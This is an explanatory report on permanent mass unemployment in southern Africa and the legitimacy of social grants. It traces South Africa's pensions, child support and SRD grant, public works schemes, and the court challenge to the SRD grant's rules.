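# Income without work in societies with permanent mass unemployment

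## What is permanent mass unemployment, and what does it mean for income without work to be legitimate?

Southern Africa has some of the highest unemployment in the world and some of the largest systems of state cash payments outside the rich countries. In South Africa about a third of the labour force is unemployed, and the state pays two people in five a monthly cash grant, funded by taxes rather than by recipients' contributions. Unemployment on this scale has lasted about fifty years, through booms, recessions and the end of apartheid. Welfare states elsewhere mostly assumed that nearly everyone fit to work would have a job, so they could put off asking on what grounds a person may have an income without working for it, and who accepts those grounds. Southern Africa cannot avoid these questions, and richer countries would face them too if AI made most human labour surplus.

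Suppose a woman of 66 lives in an Eastern Cape village with her grown son, her daughter and the daughter's two children, and neither the son nor the daughter has a job. At 2026/27 rates, the grandmother gets an old-age grant of R2,400 a month, and the daughter gets a child support grant of R580 for each child. That makes R3,560, or R712 a head, and two-thirds of it will stop when the grandmother dies. Until 2020 South Africa had no grant for adults like the son and daughter, who are fit to work but have no income of their own. The one it has now, the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, would add R370 each if they applied and qualified. Such homes are not rare. Ipsos' *4 in 10 South Africans depend on government grants*, based on a poll of 3,600 adults in June and July 2026, found that 52% of households had one earner or none.

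### Who counts as unemployed

Statisticians count people as unemployed only if they have no work, are looking for some and could start a job. The official or narrow unemployment rate divides the number of such people by the labour force, which is everyone who either has a job or meets that test. The narrow rate therefore falls when someone gives up looking, even though nobody has found a job. To correct for this, the expanded rate also counts people who want work but have stopped looking. Many of them are discouraged job-seekers, who do not search because they see little prospect of finding anything (Kathrada, 2026, *South Africa's unemployment rate rises to 33.7% in third quarter*).

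In 2025, South Africa's statistics office replaced its "expanded" unemployment rate with a slightly broader measure, LU3. According to Stats SA's *Beyond the Unemployment Rate*, LU3 also counts people who are available for work but, for reasons the expanded rate did not cover, are not searching, and people who are searching but could not start work immediately. The switch made little difference to the level. The last expanded rate, for the second quarter of 2025, was 42.9%, and the first LU3 rate, a quarter later, was 42.4%.

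SAnews' *Unemployment marginally increases in third quarter* (2026) reports the latest survey, which covers the third quarter of 2026. South Africa had 16.8 million people in work and 8.6 million unemployed, a narrow unemployment rate of 33.7%. Another 3.7 million were discouraged, 860,000 were available but not looking for other reasons, and 44,000 were looking but unable to start. Including these groups, about 13.2 million out of 30 million were jobless, or 44.0%. Among people aged 15 to 34, the narrow rate was 47.3%, down 0.1 percentage points from the previous quarter. But Kathrada points out that youth employment also fell, so the rate improved because young people left the labour force.

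The neighbouring countries survey less often, and their figures need more care. Namibia's figures date from its 2023 census. Xinhua's *Namibia's jobless rate at 36.9 pct in 2023* (2025) reports that 546,805 of the 1.88 million people aged 15 and over were in work, or 29%. allAfrica's *Namibia* (2026) puts the unemployment rate above 54% on broader definitions, and a second allAfrica article from 2026 puts the youth rate at 44.4%.

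The Statistics Botswana home page still shows an unemployment rate of 27.6%, from a quarterly survey in early 2024. The agency's *Botswana Multi Topic Household Survey 2024/25 Labour Force Preliminary Stats Brief* gives a newer figure of 21.0%, but it comes from a different survey, so the gap does not show that unemployment fell. Since the same household survey in 2015/16, the narrow rate has risen from 17.6% to 21.0%, while the expanded rate has dropped from about a third to 27.3%, probably because people who had given up looking for work began to search again.

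In Lesotho, the narrow unemployment rate rose from 22.5% in 2019 to 30% in 2024. The government responded in July 2025 by declaring a two-year state of disaster, according to GroundUp's *Lesotho declares unemployment a national disaster*. A month earlier, footage of thousands of young people crowding into army recruitment centres had spread on social media. Of the five countries, only Eswatini had a fall in unemployment in its latest survey, from 35.4% in 2023 to 33.5% in 2025, according to APA's *Eswatini unemployment falls to 33.5 percent*.

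| Country | Period | Narrow rate | Expanded rate | Youth, narrow rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Third quarter 2026 | 33.7% | 44.0% | 47.3% | SAnews |
| Namibia | 2023 | 36.9% | over 54% | 44.4% | Xinhua; allAfrica; allAfrica |
| Botswana | 2024/25 | 21.0% | 27.3% | 28.9% | Statistics Botswana |
| Lesotho | 2024 | 30% | – | 39% | GroundUp |
| Eswatini | 2025 | 33.5% | – | 52.2% | APA |

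Mass unemployment is permanent if it persists even when the economy is doing well, since a high rate in a single year could be due to a slump. South Africa's narrow unemployment rate has stayed above 20% throughout this century, including at the peak of the boom that ended in 2008, when the economy had been growing at around 5% a year.

### Why the jobs are missing

Economists call permanent mass unemployment structural, meaning that it persists through good and bad years because the economy has too few jobs for its people. In South Africa, its history starts with land. Before conquest, most African households lived from their own fields and herds. Settlers and colonial governments took most of that land, and the Natives Land Act of 1913 barred Africans from buying or renting land outside reserves that made up about 7% of the country, a share that a 1936 law raised to about 13%. Taxes payable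 only in cash pushed men out of the crowded reserves to work in the mines and on white-owned farms. Mine owners and farmers had lobbied for much of this because they wanted cheap labour, which independent peasants had little reason to supply.

In many poor countries a person with neither land nor a job sells vegetables, mends shoes or drives a taxi. Apartheid governments closed off much of this work too. They controlled where Africans could live and rationed their trading licences, and the police chased hawkers off city streets. Most families came to depend on somebody's wage.

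While South African employers were short of workers, low wages kept people poor, but there was no mass unemployment. The gold mines recruited as far away as Malawi. In the mid-1970s the shortage turned into a surplus. Growth slowed, farmers replaced workers with tractors and harvesters and put them off the land, and mines and factories invested in machines, while the number of people who needed a wage kept rising. The date is approximate because the state had barely tried to measure African unemployment before then, and the pass laws kept many jobless people out of sight in the reserves. Democracy removed the legal barriers to movement and trade in the 1990s, but it did not bring back the land or the demand for unskilled labour. The fall in demand also affected Lesotho, as South African mines shed most of their Basotho workers from about 1990.

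*Promises and limits* (2026), a summary by the economists Timothy Köhler, Ben Stanwix and Haroon Bhorat for the South African policy forum Econ3x3, lists what keeps unemployed South Africans out of work today: too few vacancies, skills that do not match what employers want, the cost of searching, and barriers to self-employment. About two-thirds of the unemployed are already looking for work, so lack of effort cannot be the main problem. The economists also note that only about 15% of South African workers are self-employed, against at least 30% in a typical middle-income economy, and that closing this gap would nearly halve unemployment if nothing else changed.

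The arithmetic holds on the 2026 figures. If the roughly 14.3 million employees were 70% of all workers instead of 85%, another 3.6 million people would be working for themselves, and the narrow unemployment rate would fall only to about 20%. Even that is probably too hopeful, because the new traders would be selling to the same poor customers as the old ones. Economists also argue about how far union wages and labour law add to the shortage of jobs. Whichever side is right, the son in the Eastern Cape household cannot end the shortage by trying harder, and arguments about his claim to an income have to start from that fact.

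### What the state pays

South Africa's grants developed mainly for people who are not expected to work. The table lists the main grants for 2026/27, using figures from *South Africa* (Damons, 2026), an article for the news agency GroundUp.

| Grant | Meant for | Monthly value | Beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child support | Children in poor households | R580 | 12.3 million |
| SRD | Unemployed adults with almost no other income | R370 | 8.2 million (projected) |
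| Old-age | Older people with low incomes | R2,400 | 4.2 million |
| Disability | Adults who cannot work because of a disability | R2,400 | 1.1 million |
| Others, such as foster care | Smaller groups | R1,295 (foster care) | 0.4 million |
| **All grants** | | | **26.2 million** |

Grant beneficiaries make up 40% of the population, up from a quarter in 2006/07. Spending will be just under R290 billion this year. According to Mail & Guardian's *Social Grants get R292.8bn boost* (2026), the finance minister's February budget planned for R292.8 billion and 26.5 million beneficiaries, but fewer children and SRD applicants joined the rolls than the Treasury expected. Grants cost 3.6% of GDP in 2025/26, up from 2.8% in 2006/07, but their share of government spending was 11.2% in both years. Köhler et al. put the cost slightly lower, at roughly 3.3% of GDP, which is still more than double the average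 for middle-income countries.

Multiplying each grant's value by its number of beneficiaries gives the old-age grant about two-fifths of the budget, for 16% of beneficiaries, and the SRD grant about an eighth, for 31%. Unemployed adults are now inside the system, but their grant of R370 is about 15% of the median income per head, which suggests that legislators think their claim is weak.

Sources give totals that seem to conflict. Köhler and his co-authors write of 26 million grants going to 19 million recipients, while Damons writes of 26.2 million people receiving grants. The totals differ mostly because they count different things. A grant is one monthly payment, the beneficiary is the person it is meant for, and the recipient is the person who collects the money. The Eastern Cape household has three grants and three beneficiaries (the grandmother and the two children) but two recipients,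 because the daughter collects for both children. The number of grants matters for the cost of the system, while the number of recipients is a better guide to votes or gratitude, since children don't vote or collect the money themselves.

Two other figures are easy to confuse with these. Ipsos finds that 40% of adults say they receive a grant, which matches the 40% figure for the whole population only by coincidence. Köhler and his co-authors find that two-thirds of South Africans live in a household that gets at least one grant. The son belongs to this last group but to none of the others.

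### Legitimacy from three sides

Legitimacy here means a belief, shared among those who pay, those who receive and those left out, that the state is right to pay someone an income. It is distinct from legality and from good justification, since most taxpayers may resent a well-justified grant and everyone may support a badly justified one. Surveys can capture some of this belief, but conduct reveals more, such as whether taxpayers vote for cuts, whether people who qualify are ashamed to apply, and whether those without a grant protest against it or demand one of their own.

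Nearly everyone pays value-added tax, charged at 15% on most purchases, as Ipsos notes in a footnote, so a grandmother helps to fund her own pension. The usual description of those who pay as a small group counts only income tax. Ipsos found that only 24% of adults reported earning more than R9,000 a month, slightly above the level of about R8,250 at which people under 65 start to pay income tax. The real share may be somewhat higher, because some respondents would not disclose their income. Earners also support other people privately. In more than a third of single-earner households, four or more people live on the one income. An earner who already feeds a jobless brother may welcome a grant that takes over part of the burden, or may feel that he is paying twice.

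For recipients, legitimacy concerns whether they see the money as their due, as charity or as something to hide. This may differ between grants. Ipsos found that 49% of women and 31% of men receive a grant, and that women mostly draw child support while men more often draw the SRD grant. A woman who draws child support relies on her child's claim, while a man who draws the SRD grant has to make a claim for himself, as an adult without work.

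Public debate most easily forgets the people left out of the grants. More than 5 million jobless people do not receive the SRD grant. The expanded count puts the jobless at 13.2 million, and the grant has 8.2 million beneficiaries, some of whom fall outside that count. Working people who earn slightly too much to qualify are left out as well. People who are left out can disagree with taxpayers about whether the system is legitimate. The Treasury expects tighter checks to cut the number of beneficiaries of grants other than the SRD to 17.1 million by 2029/30 and to save R6.2 billion. Taxpayers may trust the system more after such checks, but a mother who loses a child's grant through a clerical error will trust it less.

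Governments, courts, campaigners and recipients have defended income without work on six main grounds:

- **Incapacity:** children, old people and disabled people cannot earn, so others must provide for them.
- **Emergency:** a disaster has cut people off from their earnings, and the state should help until it passes.
- **Constitutional right:** South Africa's constitution promises social assistance to people who cannot support themselves and their dependants.
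- **A share of wealth:** citizens jointly own the country's land and minerals, and the payment is their portion of the proceeds.
- **Return for work:** the money is pay for something useful, such as public works or the care of children.
- **Peace:** without the payments, hunger would lead to crime and revolt.

If incapacity justifies income without work, the grandmother and the children have a claim, but the son, who is able to work, does not. An emergency would justify supporting him too, but only until someone declares it over. The SRD grant began as an emergency measure in 2020, and in October 2026 the government extended it again, to March 2028.

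## Whom do states pay without asking for work, and why?

Incapacity is the oldest of these grounds and the least disputed. Paying people who cannot earn does not weaken the work norm, the shared belief that adults who can work should work for their income. In a 2015 national survey, 83% of South Africans wanted a higher old-age pension, and 52% still wanted it if people like themselves had to pay more tax (Jeremy Seekings, *The legitimacy of claims made on kin and state in South Africa*, 2018).

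Somebody has to decide at what age a person is too old to work, and whether relatives should pay instead of the state. For 65 years, South African governments based much of this decision on race.

### A pension for poor whites

In 1924 a coalition of Afrikaner nationalists and the mainly white Labour Party came to power in South Africa promising to protect "civilised" labour. *Not a Single White Person Should Be Allowed to Go Under* (Seekings 2007) puts the "poor whites" at just under a tenth of the white population. They were far from the poorest people in the country, but a growing number of Africans earned more than they did, and the government wanted to reverse that. It found jobs for those fit to work, often by replacing Africans. The state railways and harbours alone employed about 25,000 such men by 1929. However, a commission under the MP B. J. Pienaar found that only about 4% of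 white workers were unemployed, and that most poor whites were not fit to work. The commission proposed a pension for them because jobs could not help them.

Under South Africa's Old Age Pensions Act of 1928, white people aged 65 and over could draw up to £30 a year. Coloured (the South African term for people of mixed descent) pensioners could draw up to £18. Both groups had to pass a means test, which limits a grant to people whose income and property fall below a set level. The Act excluded Africans and Indians.

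Parliament could have included Africans. In 1924 a civil servant, James Collie, had drawn up eight possible schemes, all of which paid Africans a third of the white rate. Because so many more Africans were poor, up to 40% of the money would have gone to them. MPs who wanted to leave Africans out said that the country could not afford to include them and that nobody could check their ages, although Collie had proposed that doctors or magistrates certify old people's infirmity instead. One member of the Pienaar Commission also worried that pensioners in town would not return to their rural homes. A few years later another official commission reported that individual poverty was rare among Africans because each man shared his food. Seekings finds no evidence that the government assessed Africans' needs before excluding them, and concludes that it acted on a racist judgement of what they deserved.

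Race also helps to explain why the money came from taxes. Much of continental Europe paid pensions out of insurance funds that workers and employers paid into. In South Africa, a fund for white workers only would have made them more expensive to employ than Africans, and a fund for all workers would have paid Africans too. Insurance would also have done nothing for people who were already old. A tax-funded pension avoided all three outcomes. Nobody has to earn a South African grant through a job, a feature that began partly as a way to pay whites and not Africans. Because of this feature, some scholars have since seen in the grants the beginnings of a basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no duty to work.

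African leaders objected once the payments started. In 1930 the Transkeian Territories General Council, an African council in the eastern Cape, protested, "We also pay tax and should share in pensions."

### Africans join, at lower rates

Jan Smuts's wartime government admitted Africans and Indians to the pension scheme in 1944. *The 1944 Pension Laws Amendment Bill* (Sagner 1998) gives the maximum for Africans as £12 a year in cities, £9 in towns and £6 in the countryside. Even the city rate was only two-fifths of what Parliament had granted white pensioners 16 years earlier.

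Historians differ on how generous a step this was. Seekings (2000), in *The Origins of Social Citizenship in Pre-Apartheid South Africa*, argues that the state first accepted responsibility for the welfare of all South Africans in these years. Sagner thinks the government was mostly lukewarm about African welfare, and lists among its motives the growing poverty of the reserves, which threatened the supply of migrant workers to the mines and towns. The rates fit Sagner's account better.

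Officials saw the pension as relief for the destitute, while old people believed they had earned it through decades of taxes and low wages. In 1954 a pensions inspector complained that applicants in his district treated the grant as a right. To prove their age, applicants had to say which historical events they remembered, and they studied the answers beforehand. The number of African pensioners rose from 104,000 in the mid-1940s to 207,000 in the early 1950s, but officials had estimated that 367,000 qualified. The National Party, which won power in 1948, pressed magistrates to read the rules as narrowly as possible. A 1931 clause already let magistrates consider whether an applicant could still earn something, so reaching pensionable age was not enough to prove incapacity.

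Magistrates also noticed that whole families were living on one old person's pension, and many complained, rightly or not, that this made young men idle. The complaint is nearly as old as the African pension, so officials worried from early on that money for people who could not work was supporting people who could.

The last apartheid government raised African pensions to the white rate in 1993, but women could still claim at 60 and men only at 65. *Deserving Individuals and Groups* (Seekings, 2007) describes a lawsuit that four men in their early sixties from Port Elizabeth brought over this difference in 2006. Officials replied that women of that age had had fewer chances to provide for themselves, citing, among other evidence, the schooling of African men and women aged 60 to 64. In survey data that Seekings analysed, 39% of the women and 33% of the men had no schooling. But a fifth of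 those men earned too much to qualify for a pension at any age. Among the men poor enough to qualify, 37% had no schooling, so the gap almost disappeared.

Between 2008 and 2010 the government lowered the qualifying age for men to 60 in steps. In defending the government's case in court, officials had moved from asking whether a person can earn now to asking whether people like them had a fair chance to earn in the past. A young man who went to a bad school and has never found a job could make the same argument.

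### Money for children

The apartheid state paid a maintenance grant to poor single mothers, but hardly any Africans received it. Extending it to every poor family at the old rates would have cost far more than the new democratic government was willing to spend. A committee led by the social policy researcher Francie Lund began work in December 1995 and reported in August 1996. It proposed paying much less per child but reaching many more children. Officials took the first applications on 1 April 1998, a pace Lund later called "breakneck speed" for a national reform.

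The committee started from the most basic costs of raising a child and arrived at about R70 a month, when the old-age pension was R410 (South African Child Gauge, 2016). The grant began at R100, for children under seven, with a target of three million children (Patel and Plagerson, 2016, *The evolution of the Child Support Grant*). It went to whoever mainly looked after the child, related or not, because so many children lived apart from their parents.

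Governments then raised the age limit in steps, extending the grant to children under nine from 2003, under eleven from 2004, under fourteen from 2005 and under eighteen by 2012. By April 2006 the state was paying about 7 million child support grants a month, compared with 230,000 child allowances at the old grant's peak. The old-age pension, which Seekings and the economist Nicoli Nattrass had called the most important instrument of redistribution in the budget, still took more than half of all spending on grants in 2002/03. Four years later its share was 37%, and child support's had reached 31%.

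The amount per child has stayed low and is now about a quarter of the old-age pension. Children are at least as unable to earn as the old, so inability to earn cannot alone explain the gap. Part of the reason is that a child's grant is paid to an adult who might be earning. In the 2015 survey, people who strongly favoured higher pensions were much more ambivalent about child support, which goes mostly to poor mothers.

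### Pensions in the neighbouring countries

| Country | First paid | Age | Means test | Main reason governments gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 1929; Africans from 1944 | 60; men 65 until 2008 | Yes | Poverty among old whites, later among all old people |
| Namibia | 1949 for whites; Africans from 1973 | 60 | No | Inherited from South African rule; kept after independence to undo inequality |
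| Botswana | 1996 | 65 at the start | No | Extended families were giving less support |
| Lesotho | 2004 | 70 at the start | No, but people with another state pension do not qualify | Poverty in old age |
| Eswatini | 2005 | 60 | On paper, though officials seldom applied it | Grandparents were raising children orphaned by AIDS |

Botswana's government introduced a pension because it thought that families no longer looked after their elderly. In the 1930s, white South African officials had kept Africans off the pension on the theory that African families supported their own elderly relatives. Lesotho, which is much poorer than its neighbours, set the pension age at 70 to keep the cost down, but it paid for the scheme from its own revenue, without waiting for donors. Where everyone past a certain age qualifies, officials don't have to judge whether each person can still work.

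### Work for the able-bodied

South Africa's governments did not offer adults of working age an income without work. The African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that has led every government since 1994, promised in its election programme that year to do more for the old, the disabled and the sick, but said that "a system of 'handouts' for the unemployed should be avoided". Seekings points out that this division, which South Africa shares with the richer welfare states, makes sense only if few people are out of work and workers can insure themselves against short periods of unemployment.

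Unemployment insurance in South Africa has never covered many of the jobless. According to Hallink's *Reparative Histories, the Welfare State, and the Future of Income Assistance*, the government set up the Unemployment Insurance Fund in 1937 mainly for skilled white workers. In 1951, 1.25% of its 550,000 contributors were African. Later governments removed the racial rules, but the fund still excludes people who have never had a formal job, because they have never contributed. In 2002 the Taylor Committee, a government inquiry, cited a finding that the fund was paying less than 6% of the unemployed. The committee favoured phasing in a basic income, but the government did not adopt the proposal.

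The state instead offered able-bodied people public works, which are low-paid temporary jobs created for the unemployed. The largest scheme, the Expanded Public Works Programme, started in 2004. It hires people to repair roads, clear litter and invasive plants, or care for the sick at home, usually for a few months. Officials count a job of a few weeks as one "work opportunity", the same as a job of a year, so the total of around a million a year represents far fewer full-time posts. In 2025 the legal minimum on the programme was R15.83 an hour, 55% of the ordinary minimum wage.

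The Community Work Programme, which began as a pilot in 2007, comes closer to providing a steady income. Participants work two days a week, or about 100 days a year, and can stay on year after year. Local people help choose the tasks, such as food gardens, school repairs and home care. At the 2025 minimum, 100 eight-hour days a year pay an average of about R1,050 a month, nearly three times the SRD grant. The programme had about a quarter of a million participants at its peak.

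Botswana's Ipelegeng programme, which took its present form in 2008, hires people for a month at a time to work six-hour days, mostly clearing bush and litter. In the late 2010s it paid labourers P567 a month and employed between 60,000 and 70,000 people at once. More people want places than the programme can offer, so officials rotate them, and someone who has worked for a month may have to wait several months for another turn.

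The Cape Town survey experiments Seekings ran in 2009 suggest that token work of this kind could make a transfer more acceptable. Interviewers described an imaginary person to nearly 3,000 people in their twenties, changing the details at random, and asked whether that person deserved a government grant. About 24% of respondents said yes when the person did not want work, compared with 72% when the person was sick with AIDS.

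Other questions were about a guest, usually a relative, who had come to stay. If the guest sat at home without looking for work, or did not help in the house, more respondents wanted the guest to leave than to stay. If the guest looked for work, or helped with cooking and cleaning, nearly everyone said the guest should stay. Cooking and cleaning bring in no money, so respondents probably cared that the guest showed a willingness to contribute. This evidence is indirect, because the survey covered young city people and asked about lodging with family, not about public works.

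Token work probably reassures taxpayers, but workers on the Expanded Public Works Programme have repeatedly marched for permanent jobs. A woman who sweeps streets for a city compares her pay with that of the city's own sweepers, and a sum that looks generous as a grant looks low as a wage. The programme also turns most of the unemployed away. Even if nobody took two turns, a million short jobs a year would reach only about one in nine of the 8.6 million unemployed, and jobless people often accuse councillors of giving the places to party supporters. Supervisors and tools cost money too, so the same budget supports fewer people than a plain grant would.

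### The young men in between

In *The gendered character of welfare*, Chipkin and Vidojevic argue that this system excludes young men in particular. They say the ANC saw men as breadwinners whom a growing economy would soon employ. The party had reason to doubt this, because scholars sympathetic to it had warned since the 1970s that African unemployment had been rising even in the years of fastest growth. After apartheid, between 1995 and 2002, only 19% of new male job-seekers found work, compared with 40% of new female job-seekers.

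Meanwhile the state paid mothers and grandmothers, so many young men came to depend on women's money. A man who cannot provide may find that neither his partner nor his parents treat him as an adult, and Chipkin and Vidojević think that some men respond with violence against women. Vidojević and Chipkin call this stalled passage to adulthood "waithood" in the published version of the paper. They propose a basic income as the remedy.

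A father who is his children's main caregiver can claim child support, although Chipkin and Vidojevic write that only women can. Women's unemployment rate has also stayed higher than men's, although they write that it is much lower. It rose more slowly in the years they cite, but from a higher starting point. Before 2020 a jobless young woman without children got no more from the state than a jobless young man. The rules excluded both because they were fit to work, and women collected more money mainly because they did more of the childcare.

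Their evidence on violence is even thinner. They say they are not claiming a simple causal link, and they rely on research from East Africa and on South Africa's high levels of both rape and male unemployment. Stronger evidence would require comparing men who have an income with similar men who have none.

They are right, though, that the system made little provision for such men. Public works did not fill the gap, because the Expanded Public Works Programme aims to give 60% of its places to women, and women have held most of the places on the Community Work Programme. Many men lived off their mothers' pensions instead. Sagner and Mtati studied this in Khayelitsha, a township of Cape Town, in *Politics of pension sharing in urban South Africa*. Many pensioners there shared their money partly because they doubted that anyone would help them later if they did not. They put grandchildren before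 grown children, and a son who had neglected his duties to the family might get nothing. Jobless men can now apply for the SRD grant as well, but it pays R210 a month less than the grant for a child.

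## What happened when South Africa began to pay unemployed adults?

South Africa rejected an income for unemployed adults 18 years before it began to pay one. In *Transforming the Present* (2002), the Taylor Committee, formally the Committee of Inquiry into a Comprehensive System of Social Security for South Africa, recommended a basic income for everyone in the country. According to Frye, the grant would have been R100 a month in 2000 prices, and the state would have recovered the money from better-off people through taxes. According to figures in the Mail & Guardian, the grant would have added R47 billion a year to public spending, and taxes might have recovered R22 billion of that. The committee expected the grant to nearly end extreme poverty and wanted to phase it in between 2005 and 2015.

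Zola Skweyiya, the minister of social development, liked the principle but told reporters that the public service could not deliver such a grant, because it was already failing many people who qualified for existing ones. Trevor Manuel, the finance minister, called the proposal unaffordable "populism", according to Pambazuka News (2002). Joel Netshitenzhe, the government's chief spokesman, objected on principle, telling the Mail & Guardian that the government wanted economic growth to bring people "out of dependency". In the meantime the government offered food parcels for three months, starter packs for small farmers, and R11 billion to extend child support to older children.

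In *Redistributive politics and the temporalities of crisis*, Fouksman and Dawson (2023) give the Treasury's worry about cost and the ANC's dislike of handouts as reasons for the refusal. The dislike of handouts probably mattered more, because the economy was booming when Skweyiya called for a basic income again in late 2006, and the Cabinet still asked for "exit strategies" from grants, such as training and public works. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Cabinet pours cold water on basic income grant* (2006), the Cabinet's statement described most beneficiaries as able-bodied. That description fits only the mothers who collected the money for their children, not the children, pensioners and disabled people the grants were meant for.

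### Emergency relief, a year at a time

On 27 March 2020 the government locked the country down against Covid-19 and forbade people to leave home except for essentials. Nearly half of households ran out of money for food in April. Poor adults who were fit to work were usually told to find a job, but that made no sense while the state was keeping them indoors. On 21 April the government announced the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, which would pay R350 a month for six months. Officials adapted it from a little-used form of short-term aid of the same name. Tito Mboweni, then finance minister, stressed that the grant was temporary and worried that people would become "agitated" when it stopped.

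The table lists each date on which the grant was due to end, with the main events in the period before it.

| Due to end | What happened in the period |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Adults with no income and no other grant receive R350 a month. A court opens the grant to asylum seekers and holders of special permits. |
| January 2021 | First extension, for three months |
| April 2021 | Second extension, for three months. The government then lets the grant lapse. |
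| March 2022 | The grant returns on 25 July 2021, after riots and looting that killed more than 300 people. Adults who collect child support can now apply. |
| March 2023 | The grant moves from disaster law to the Social Assistance Act. The income limit falls to R350 a month, then rises to R624. |
| March 2024 | The Treasury cuts the grant's budget from R44 billion to R36 billion. |
| March 2025 | The amount rises to R370. |
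| March 2026 | One-year extension, no increase |
| March 2027 | One-year extension, no increase |
| March 2028 | One-year extension, announced in October 2026 |

The rules changed most in April 2022. The state of disaster was ending, so the government had to put the grant on a new legal basis, and in doing so it tightened the income limit and required people to apply online. Between March and April the number of approved applicants fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to the High Court judgment on the grant's rules, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). Black Sash, a rights organisation, sued in June 2022. The government settled and raised the limit to R624, then the official food poverty line, which is the monthly cost of enough food for one person.

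The income limit for the grant is still R624. By March 2026 the food poverty line had reached R855, and the grant would have had to be about R460 to keep pace with prices since 2020, according to *Vulnerable people will lose their grants* (2026), a statement by the Universal Basic Income Coalition, an alliance of unions and campaign groups. An applicant today therefore has to be poorer than an applicant in 2022, and the grant buys less.

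### Applying for the grant

The jobless son in the Eastern Cape household can apply because he is between 18 and 59, draws no grant for himself and does not live in a state-funded institution. Since April 2022, applicants have not had to be unemployed, but they must have "insufficient means", which the rules define as an income of no more than R624 a month. The rules also exclude anyone who unreasonably refuses a job or a place in education, though Fouksman and Dawson noted in 2023 that the state could not enforce this.

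Unemployed adults have to apply for the grant online. The form asks how they usually get their basic necessities and how much money they received in the past month, including gifts. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which pays all the grants, then checks the records of the home affairs department, the tax service, the Unemployment Insurance Fund and the student aid scheme. It also asks the banks how much money came into each applicant's account that month. SASSA refuses anyone whose bank figure is above R624, and it uses the bank figure whenever that conflicts with the state's records. It repeats these checks every month, and recipients must confirm every three months that they still qualify.

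The bank check ignores what a deposit was for. If an applicant's mother sends him R700 to buy the household's groceries, he is over the limit and loses that month's R370. Officials also update the state's records late, so a man who lost his job a year ago may still appear to have one. He has 90 days to appeal, but the rules bar any evidence that he did not give with his application, so he can hardly prove that the records are wrong. The campaigners' lawyers say that 99% of appeals fail, as Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. Even among approved applicants, 10% to 15% went unpaid each month, as both sides accepted in the High Court.

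Nobody knows exactly how many people SASSA wrongly refuses. In October 2021 a research unit at the University of Cape Town and a Treasury team estimated that the checks falsely rejected 35% of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million, mainly because the employment data were one to two years old. The campaigners gave a similar figure of 33% in August 2026. To get a better estimate, researchers would have to trace a sample of refused applicants and find out what they live on.

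A larger number of poor people are outside the grant. The coalition estimates that 17.4 million working-age people have incomes below the food poverty line, while the state budgets for about 8 million grants. Errors do not explain the whole difference, since some of these people have incomes between R624 and R855 and others never apply. But the budget leaves little room for the rest, because this year's R35.6 billion covers almost exactly 8 million grants of R370 a month for a year. GroundUp reports that the Treasury cut the budget from R36.9 billion in October because fewer people than expected were receiving the grant. Strict checks therefore lower spending, and the Treasury then uses the lower spending to justify a smaller budget.

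### The right to social assistance in court

In 2023 the Institute for Economic Justice, an economic policy think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises grant recipients and applicants, asked the High Court to strike down most of these rules. They relied on section 27 of the constitution, which gives everyone a right of access to social security, including social assistance "if they are unable to support themselves and their dependants". The state must take reasonable measures "within its available resources" to achieve this right progressively. The institute submitted sworn statements from 79 grant applicants. The state did not answer their accounts of wrongful refusal and missed payments.

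For income without work, the important phrase in the constitution is "unable to support themselves". For most of the twentieth century South African officials took inability to mean age, infirmity or disability, but the constitution does not specify a cause. In this case the Treasury named unemployment as the main reason people cannot support themselves. It argued that the state must test a claimant's means, but not that a healthy man without a job can support himself. Both sides accepted that the son in the Eastern Cape may have a claim on the state. They disagreed about how poor he must be, how he must prove it, and how much the state can afford to give him.

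On 23 January 2025, Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the campaigners on almost every point. He held that SASSA must also accept applications at its offices, as it does for other grants. He narrowed "income" to regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" to regular money that the person has a legal right to receive, so a gift from a relative would no longer count. He struck down the checks against state records and bank accounts, the ban on new evidence in appeals, and the rule that payments stop if the budget runs out. He also declared the R624 limit and the R370 amount invalid, because the state had let both lose value without a good explanation. He left the government to set the new amounts and gave it four months to produce a plan for raising them.

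Twala's strongest finding was that the government never explained where it got the money for a R20 increase or why it chose that amount. It had told him that it could not afford any increase, then raised the grant while the case was running. The Constitutional Court had already ruled that the state must explain its choices when someone challenges a social policy. Twala also found that officials used the checks to keep eligible people out and save money, which he held to be unlawful regardless of the budget.

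Other parts of the judgment are easier to attack. Twala held that the grant is permanent because it now falls under the Social Assistance Act like other grants, but the regulations that create it carry an end date, and the Act had always included short-term relief of distress. He agreed that the state needs safeguards against fraud, yet he struck down both checks that use outside information, which left SASSA with little more than the applicant's own declaration. On cost, he cited a 2004 case about grants for permanent residents, which concerned an increase of less than 2% in the grant budget. In this case, the Treasury estimated that the new definition of income alone would cost up to R60 billion a year, when all grants together cost about R250 billion.

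Twala gave the government leave to appeal in March 2025, citing the case's "complexity and seriousness" (Damons 2025, *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*), and the old rules have stayed in use since. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons reports that Gilbert Marcus, for the Treasury, accused the High Court of directing how the government spends its money and said the campaigners' demands would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, replied that the state had shown the judges only the highest possible costs. He said the R20 increase had cost about R2 billion a year, less than 1% of the grant budget, and that the social development department itself had considered amounts between R430 and R663 in 2023.

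The Treasury's estimates have changed considerably. In October it said that upholding the ruling would let between 3 million and 13 million more people qualify and could raise the grant's cost from about R36 billion to R74 billion a year. At R370 a month, R74 billion would pay about 16.7 million people. Adding 13 million recipients would bring the total to 21 million and the cost to R93 billion, the lower of the two figures Marcus gave in August. The higher figure must therefore also include a larger grant.

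The judges pressed hardest on the online-only rule. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why people "without the means to even buy a cellphone" could not get help at SASSA's offices, and Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since the lockdown. Herman van Eeden, for SASSA, answered that about 15 million people are on the system and that handling their cases manually would cause "administrative paralysis". Marcus pointed to self-service kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. The court reserved judgment and had not ruled by late November 2026.

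### The fight over a permanent grant

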